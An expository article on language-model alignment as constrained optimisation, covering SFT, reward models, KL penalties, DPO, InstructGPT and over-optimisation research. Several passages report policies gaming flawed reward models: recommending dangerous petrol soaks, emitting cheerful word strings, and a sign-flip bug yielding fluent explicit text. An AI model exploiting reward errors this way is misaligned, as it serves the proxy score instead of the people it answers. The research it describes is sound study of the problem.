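# Learning from preferences while staying close to expert demonstrations: alignment as constrained optimisation

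## Demonstrations, preferences and the constraint between them

In machine learning, alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. A large language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, whose writers varied widely in skill and care. Developers therefore train the model further before release. They use two sources of human judgement: examples of good answers, and verdicts on which of two answers is better. Robotics researchers use the same two sources, with recorded movements instead of text.

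Constrained optimisation is one way to combine demonstrations and preferences. The developer turns the preferences into a numerical reward, then searches for the model that earns the most reward while staying within a fixed distance of the expert's behaviour. The limit is needed because the reward is an estimate from limited data, and optimising it hard tends to produce behaviour that it scores too highly.

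### What each kind of data lacks

For a question such as "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?", a demonstration is an answer that an expert (a person or a stronger model) wrote for the model to imitate. To give a comparative preference, an annotator reads two answers to the question, usually both generated by a model, and marks the better one.

Suppose many experts answer the question, and their answers fall into three groups. Of these experts, 45% give a set of steps (answer a): blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, treat it, and wash the shirt. Another 45% recommend a dry cleaner (answer b). The remaining 10%, in a hurry, recommend rubbing the stain with hot water (answer c), which will probably set it.

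These demonstrations show how often experts write each answer, and frequency is a poor guide to quality. A perfect imitator would tell one person in ten to use the hot tap, and nothing in its training would favour a over b. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that training on demonstrations raises the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the weaker ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adds that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones. The same paper describes summarisation models trained on comparisons. Its labellers preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, so the comparisons must have contained information that the demonstrations lacked. The gap can be worse in safety-related tasks. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference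 Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tasks need a precise boundary between permissible and impermissible actions, which demonstrations alone do not supply.

Comparisons have a different gap. Annotators who compared a, b and c have expressed no view on answer d, a long and confident reply that recommends a soak in petrol. A scoring function fitted to their verdicts will still give d a score, extrapolated from the features of a, b and c. If the annotators liked length and confidence, that score may be high. The demonstrations offer a clue, since no expert wrote d. Comparisons can also be noisy. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) attributes part of the noise to annotators' uncertainty when the same model writes both answers in a pair, as is usually the case.

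### Policies and reward models

A policy $\pi(y|x)$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, raises the probability of the demonstrated answers. Its loss, which training minimises, is the average negative log-probability of those answers under the policy:

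$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big].$$

Roboticists call this procedure behavioural cloning. For the wine question, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the experts' frequencies, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Sun and van der Schaar stress that the model always continues an expert's text in training but continues its own text in use, so one early mistake can lead it into passages unlike any demonstration.

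Comparisons need a bridge from "better than" to a number, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference in reward matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Give a, b and c the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Annotators then prefer a to b about 62% of the time, and a to c about 73% of the time. A reward model is a learned function $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, which developers fit by maximising the likelihood of the recorded verdicts. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

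$$\mathcal L_{\text{R}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a reward of 0.5 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

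The Bradley–Terry model can also be false. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of rewards fits their preferences. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) doubts that real preference data often satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption, and takes this as a reason to get more out of demonstrations.

### The constrained problem and its three stand-ins

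Qian, An and colleagues (2025), in *AAPA*, state the combined problem in one line. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $D$ for some measure of the distance between distributions. The aligned policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is pure imitation, and a very large $\epsilon$ leaves pure reward maximisation.

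The trouble sits in $\pi_E$. Nobody can look up the probability that an expert would give answer d. The developer has a finite pile of answers that experts did write, and has to replace $\pi_E$ with something computable. Three replacements are in common use. They rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb E_{y\sim P}\Big[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\Big],$$

which is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value. Reverse KL puts the policy first and averages over the policy's own answers; forward KL puts the expert first and averages over the expert's.

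The standard way to keep a language model close to expert demonstrations is to limit its divergence from a model fitted to them. The developer runs SFT, freezes a copy of the result as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and limits the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is easy to estimate by sampling an answer from the policy being trained and subtracting its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from its log-probability under $\pi$. But because the divergence is measured from the SFT model and not from the experts, any error in how that model represents them carries over into the constraint. Sometimes no suitable SFT model exists, and the reference is then even further from any expert. For one dialogue dataset in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had no such model, so they fitted their reference to the preferred answers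 in the comparisons.

**The likelihood of the demonstrations.** Forward KL to the expert separates into two terms, and only one of them involves the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_E}[\log \pi_E(y|x)]}_{\text{constant}} \;-\; \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_E}[\log\pi(y|x)] \;=\; \text{constant} + \mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi).$$

A developer who keeps the SFT loss low during reward maximisation therefore bounds the forward KL without knowing $\pi_E$. Because of the constant, the minimum loss is generally not zero. A perfect imitator in the wine example has a loss of 0.949 nats, and with real data the minimum is unknown.

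**A discriminator.** Reverse KL to the expert itself, with no fitted copy in between, requires $\log \pi_E(y|x)$ at answers the policy produced, and those values are unknown. Sun and van der Schaar get round this with a device from adversarial imitation learning. They train a classifier $D_\phi$ to tell expert answers from policy answers. At its optimum the classifier outputs

$$D^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_E(y|x) + \pi(y|x)}, \quad\text{so that}\quad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}.$$

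The average of that last quantity over the policy's answers equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_E)$, and the policy can be trained to increase it. (Sun's earlier paper mistakenly prints this step as a minimisation.) The identity holds only for an optimal classifier, which changes whenever the policy changes. Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that the resulting adversarial training is unstable and computationally demanding.

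### From a limit to a price

The fitted reference gives the constrained problem an exact solution. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price $\beta \ge 0$, the dual variable, to each nat of divergence:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \epsilon\big).$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the term $\beta\epsilon$ is constant and can be dropped, which leaves the penalised problem of maximising $\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with no explicit limit on the KL. Because expected reward is linear in the policy and KL is convex, each limit $\epsilon$ that binds corresponds to some $\beta$ for which the penalised problem has the same solution. How developers choose $\beta$ in practice is a separate problem.

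To solve the penalised problem, put both terms under one average and define $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z}\Big] + \beta\log Z.$$

The denominator inside the logarithm is positive and sums to one over all answers, so it is itself a probability distribution. Call it $\pi^*$. The objective has become

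$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) start from a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. They prove that the best policy is unique and has the same form, with the exponent chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. Li and colleagues write the formula for whole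 sequences of states and actions, so it applies to a robot's movements as well as to text.

In the wine example, the SFT model gives reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for a, b and c, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factors are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives weights of about 3.325, 1.223 and 0.100, which sum to $Z \approx 4.648$. Dividing the weights by $Z$ gives the policy in the third row below.

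| β | a | b | c | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.070 | 0.726 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.263 | 0.022 | 0.847 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00001 | 0.997 | 0.758 |

A penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$ and a limit of $\epsilon = 0.157$ nats give the same policy. As $\beta$ falls, each unit of reward gained requires more divergence from the reference. Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 raises reward by 0.121 and divergence by 0.144 nats, while lowering it further to 0.1 raises reward by another 0.150 and divergence by another 0.601 nats. A policy that always gives answer a is 0.799 nats from the reference, so any limit above that has no effect here.

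The derivation also shows that any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best value is 0.768 and the untouched reference scores 0.675. Always answering $a$ earns the highest possible reward but scores only 0.601, because the divergence penalty exceeds the gain in reward. Yang and colleagues prove a companion result for the hard limit: a policy that respects the limit and comes within $\delta$ of the best expected reward lies within $\delta/\beta$ nats of $\pi^*$, however it was trained.

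Answer d shows why the policy needs to stay close to the reference. Suppose the reference gives the petrol answer a probability of one in ten thousand, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 3. At $\beta = 0.5$ its probability under the optimal policy rises to just under 1%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 99.99%. This is a small example of over-optimisation, in which the policy solves the stated problem perfectly but gives the person with the stained shirt dangerous advice. Rafailov and colleagues say one purpose of the KL term is to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. The term reduces the effect of reward errors but doesn't eliminate it, unless the reference probability is exactly zero, in which case no reward can raise it.

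A developer cannot sample directly from $\pi^*$, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers usually use reinforcement learning (RL) instead, in which they sample answers, score them, subtract the penalty and update the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a cruder method that needs no further training. It draws $n$ answers from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. With $n = 2$, the wine policy's probabilities become 0.698, 0.293 and 0.010. Its divergence from the reference is 0.157 nats and its expected reward is 0.844, compared with 0.847 for the optimal policy at almost the same divergence.

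Yang and colleagues explain this near-match by proving that best-of-$n$ and the KL-constrained optimum approach each other as answers grow longer, for a model whose tokens are independent of one another. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones. Both proofs assume that the reward is a sum of local scores along the answer, and both let $n$ grow exponentially with the answer's length. Generating that many samples is impractical for a long reply, so the theorems are more useful for explaining why best-of-$n$ does so well than as a reason to use it.

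### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

The direction of the KL divergence determines which mistakes are penalised most. Forward KL averages over the expert's answers. If the expert sometimes gives an answer and the policy never does, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the penalty. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to derive the mass-covering behaviour of ordinary language-model training, in which the model has to keep some probability wherever the data have any. Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers and is infinite when the policy gives an answer that the expert never would. It penalises dropping one of the expert's answers comparatively lightly.

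Two policies show how reverse and forward KL differ when the SFT reference stands in for the expert. A policy that always gives answer a has a reverse KL of 0.799 nats and an infinite forward KL. A policy that recommends petrol 30% of the time and otherwise answers as the reference does has a reverse KL of about 2.15 nats but a forward KL of only about 0.36. A developer therefore has reason to prefer reverse KL if the concern is strange new answers, and forward KL if it is losing good old ones.

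Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum if the policy can match its target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. When a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and the gap between them, while minimising reverse KL places it over one peak. Researchers call the second behaviour mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of the distribution).

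It is tempting to conclude that a reverse KL penalty makes a model narrow and that a forward one would keep it varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this intuition does not carry over to reward maximisation with a penalty. The penalty helps to define the target $\pi^*$, and the target may already be narrow. The closed form gives the relative probability of any two answers, with $Z$ cancelling out:

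$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The probability ratio between two answers grows exponentially with their reward gap divided by $\beta$. If answers a and b are equally likely under the reference and a's reward is 0.5 higher, a becomes 2.7 times as likely as b at $\beta = 0.5$ and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate weak regularisation, the ratio is about $10^{217}$. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every $\beta$, so a correct but unusual answer stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one. A forward KL penalty produces a different target distribution, which may also be narrow. When the target itself lacks variety, a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that target.

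The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that SFT makes a model forget more of its earlier abilities than RL does, although SFT's mass-covering loss might suggest the opposite. When SFT trains a policy to cover new demonstrations, it moves probability away from old behaviour, whereas RL adjusts the answers the policy already samples and can leave the rest unchanged.

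### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to do without both the separate reward model and the RL stage. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, starts by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big].$$

Any reward function can take this form, with the optimal policy carrying the information about which answers are better. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Substituting the expression for both answers in a pair makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

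$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

The likelihood of the verdicts now depends on policies alone. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, take the negative logarithm, and average over the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

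The wine policy agrees with the algebra. At $\beta = 0.5$, the quantity $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, is 0.232 for a, −0.268 for b and −0.768 for c. These are the original rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, each lowered by $\beta\log Z = 0.768$, so the gaps of 0.5 between them are unchanged.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the step depends on how badly the implicit reward misorders the pair. At first the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. As training goes on, the weight of pairs that the policy already orders correctly falls towards zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

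The loss no longer contains an explicit KL term. The limit on divergence enters only through $\beta$ and the reference probabilities, and the loss evaluates these probabilities only at answers that appear in the comparisons. The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not determine how probable either answer should be.

Early evidence suggested that DPO solved the constrained problem well. In one experiment, models continued film reviews with a positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure both reward and divergence. Across 22 training runs of DPO and other methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RL algorithm for this purpose, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In theory the two methods share an objective,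 so the gap reflects how well each one optimises it. A second experiment used summaries of forum posts, which have no true reward, so GPT-4 judged them. It preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. The largest model in these tests had about six billion parameters, and only the film-review experiment compared methods by how far each had moved from its reference.

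## InstructGPT: a KL penalty towards the supervised model

InstructGPT is a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fitted one model to demonstrations and a reward model to comparisons, then trained a policy to maximise the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first model.

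The penalty came from earlier work at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They replaced the learned reward $r$ with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the language model from which training started. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the second term is $\beta$ times the reverse KL. It was meant to keep some randomness in the policy and to hold it in the region where the reward model is valid. In the story task it also did part of the work, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

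Two incidents show that a penalty for straying from a language model keeps text readable but doesn't make its content good. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and used an automatic sentiment scorer as the reward, the policy produced ungrammatical strings of cheerful words. In another run, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty in a way that made the policy optimise for the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

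### Stages and data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. For the supervised stage, they wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts. They had also written 11,295 of those prompts, and the rest came from customers. For each of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model, which has six billion parameters, learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred. Most of the ranked answers came from supervised models. The RL stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels.

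Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in this way. For the largest model, supervised training took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RL stage 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

In the RL stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

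with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the training code can charge the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end. The last term is ordinary next-word prediction on text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained with $\gamma = 0$ "PPO" and those with the extra term "PPO-ptx"; the name InstructGPT refers to the second kind.

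No demonstration appears in this formula. During RL, the contractors' answers act only through $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, which serves as both the starting point and the frozen reference. If a contractor wrote an excellent answer and the supervised model failed to learn it, nothing in the RL stage pulls the policy back towards it. (The developers also shifted the reward so that demonstrations scored zero on average, which leaves the best policy unchanged.)

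The frozen model is also a compromise between imitating the experts and being useful to PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used one supervised model as a baseline for evaluation and another as the reference for RL. The baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times. Its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes raised its human ratings. The RL reference went through the demonstrations only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because this mixture helped the RL stage.

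The KL penalty constrains the optimal policy only weakly. A reward gap of 1 between two answers corresponds to a predicted 73% preference for the better one. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy multiplies the supervised model's odds of giving the better answer rather than the worse one by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Even a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference, multiplies these odds by 148. The optimum of the stated objective is therefore close to a policy that gives one answer per prompt.

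Training probably stopped far short of that point. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal policy in their sentiment task, and PPO was still significantly below it after two million sampled continuations. InstructGPT's RL stage used 256,000 continuations, so how far the model moved depended on the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

### What raters preferred and what the benchmarks lost

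Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The most relevant comparison is with the largest supervised model, which was trained on the demonstrations but not with RL. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to this model about 73% of the time, which is good evidence that training on preferences added something the demonstrations had not.

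Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly to those who had. On tasks where an answer should use only supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it usually followed harmful instructions.

Performance on standard language benchmarks fell, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

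| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the decline in performance came from supervised training, and a penalty towards the supervised model can't restore abilities that model has already lost. But the supervised baseline had lost nothing on DROP, and PPO still fell by eight points. Adding the pretraining loss reversed most of the decline with little reduction in human ratings, but it didn't reverse all of it. Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 for PPO, and PPO-ptx recovered only to 15.2.

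A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore performance on either SQuADv2 or DROP, but a pretraining weight $\gamma$ of 20 or more did. Ouyang and colleagues tested the stronger penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining loss, measuring divergence from the original GPT-3, and raising $\beta$ to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Reward also dropped sharply.

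The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty applies to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resemble a DROP question, so drift on such questions adds almost nothing to the penalty. The pretraining loss applies to a broad sample of text and limits the forward KL from that text to the policy. InstructGPT therefore has a reverse KL to the supervised model and a forward KL to pretraining text, but no direct term for the expert answers.

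### The penalty as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that maximising reward without a KL term has the wrong solution, even when the reward captures exactly what the developer wants. If one answer scores highest, the best policy gives that answer every time, which they call distribution collapse. Better exploration won't prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the true optimum.

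With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reweighted reference policy from the previous section. This policy is a Bayesian posterior, and in InstructGPT its prior is the supervised model. RL is then one way to approximate a known target, which statisticians call variational inference. Another way is to draw answers from the supervised model and discard the bad ones.

This reading distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly, two failures that look alike in the model's outputs. It also allows targets that need no reward scale. For example, to ban swearing, a developer can set the probability of every answer containing a swear word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged.

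Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that RL may be the wrong framework altogether. They credit the success of KL-penalised RL to the divergence term, because RL degenerates without it, while methods that minimise a divergence without RL get comparable results. They concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$ and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

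The word "prior" can also mislead, because this prior reflects how often contractors wrote each kind of answer, not how likely that kind of answer is to be good.

### Over-optimisation experiments

Finding out when reward maximisation starts to do harm requires measuring the true quality of answers at many points in training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then maximised a proxy's score, by RL or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold and proxy scores against the policy's divergence from its starting point.

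The gold score rises at first, then peaks and falls while the proxy continues to report progress. For RL, with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the fitted curve is

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The gain vanishes at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the divergence in nats is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the best policy lies 7.4 nats from the start, and at 54.6 nats the whole gain has gone. Larger policies gained less from the process, but they peaked at similar divergences and showed similar gaps between proxy and gold scores.

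Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the attainable proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. On this evidence, a developer can get an equally good model by stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence.

The KL penalty strongly affected human ratings in InstructGPT's tests, but it may have done nothing that stopping training at the right time would not. Ratings were poor with $\beta = 0$, best at 0.01 to 0.02, and poor again at 2. These runs had a standard length, so the penalty determined how far the policy moved from the supervised model. The penalty is still useful because a developer without a gold model doesn't know when to stop.

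In the gold-model experiments, the gold and proxy reward models are both neural networks trained in related ways, so the differences between them may not resemble the differences between a reward model and real people's judgements. If a reward model makes rare but enormous overestimates, a KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation at all. The section on χPO discusses this problem.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A correction that discouraged long answers changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

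### What a KL budget can buy

These experiments measure what particular training runs achieved. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most that any method could achieve. Their central result takes a few lines to prove. For the optimal policy,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

Averaging both sides over $\pi^*$ gives the reverse KL on the left. Averaging over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates $Z$:

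$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the wine example at $\beta = 0.5$, the two divergences are 0.157 and 0.186 nats. Half their sum is 0.172, which equals the increase in expected reward from 0.675 to 0.847.

The formula helps explain the regularity that the Bayesian account left open. When $\beta$ is large and the policy moves only a little, both divergences are close to $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$, with the variance taken over the reference policy's answers. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain in expected reward of about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The same KL divergence therefore allows a larger gain on prompts where the reference policy's answers differ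 widely in reward, and no gain where they all score the same. The approximation fails as the policy moves further from the reference.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain as a covariance, which lets a developer estimate it before training. Suppose training maximises a proxy $r$ while the quality that matters is $r'$. The change in true quality is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

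A developer can compute this number by sampling answers from the untrained model and scoring them. If the answers the proxy weights most are worse than average, the covariance is negative and perfect optimisation makes the model worse. The theory also links the damage to the size of the reward errors and to $1/\beta$, and shows that averaging several reward models reduces it under mild assumptions. When $\beta$ is small, the estimate is hard to obtain because a few very rare answers dominate it. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to estimate their optimal policy at large divergences.

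On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ sampling came close to the theoretical limit. PPO fell well below it, as did Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. Both RL methods therefore diverged more than necessary for the reward they achieved. In an InstructGPT-style pipeline, some of the measured drift from the supervised model thus comes from an inefficient optimiser. But approaching the limit with best-of-$n$ requires generating many answers to every question, which moves computation from training to use.

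### Inherited bias and lost variety

Staying near the reference model preserves its faults along with its strengths. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a base model that answers a political prompt with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time, because the reward gap of 1 divides the base model's nine-to-one odds only by $e$. Even odds would require a gap of about 2.2.

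Their remedy is to exaggerate the reward. If the two replies score 0 and 3, the neutral reply's share rises to 69% and the user's expected value rises from 1.23 to 1.69. Wang and colleagues prove that if the developer can assign any reward between 0 and a bound $B$, the best choice is to give $B$ to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy's answers, which a developer can find from samples. In tests that steered a fixed model during generation, GPT-4 judged their method at least as good as each baseline more than 66% of the time on average.

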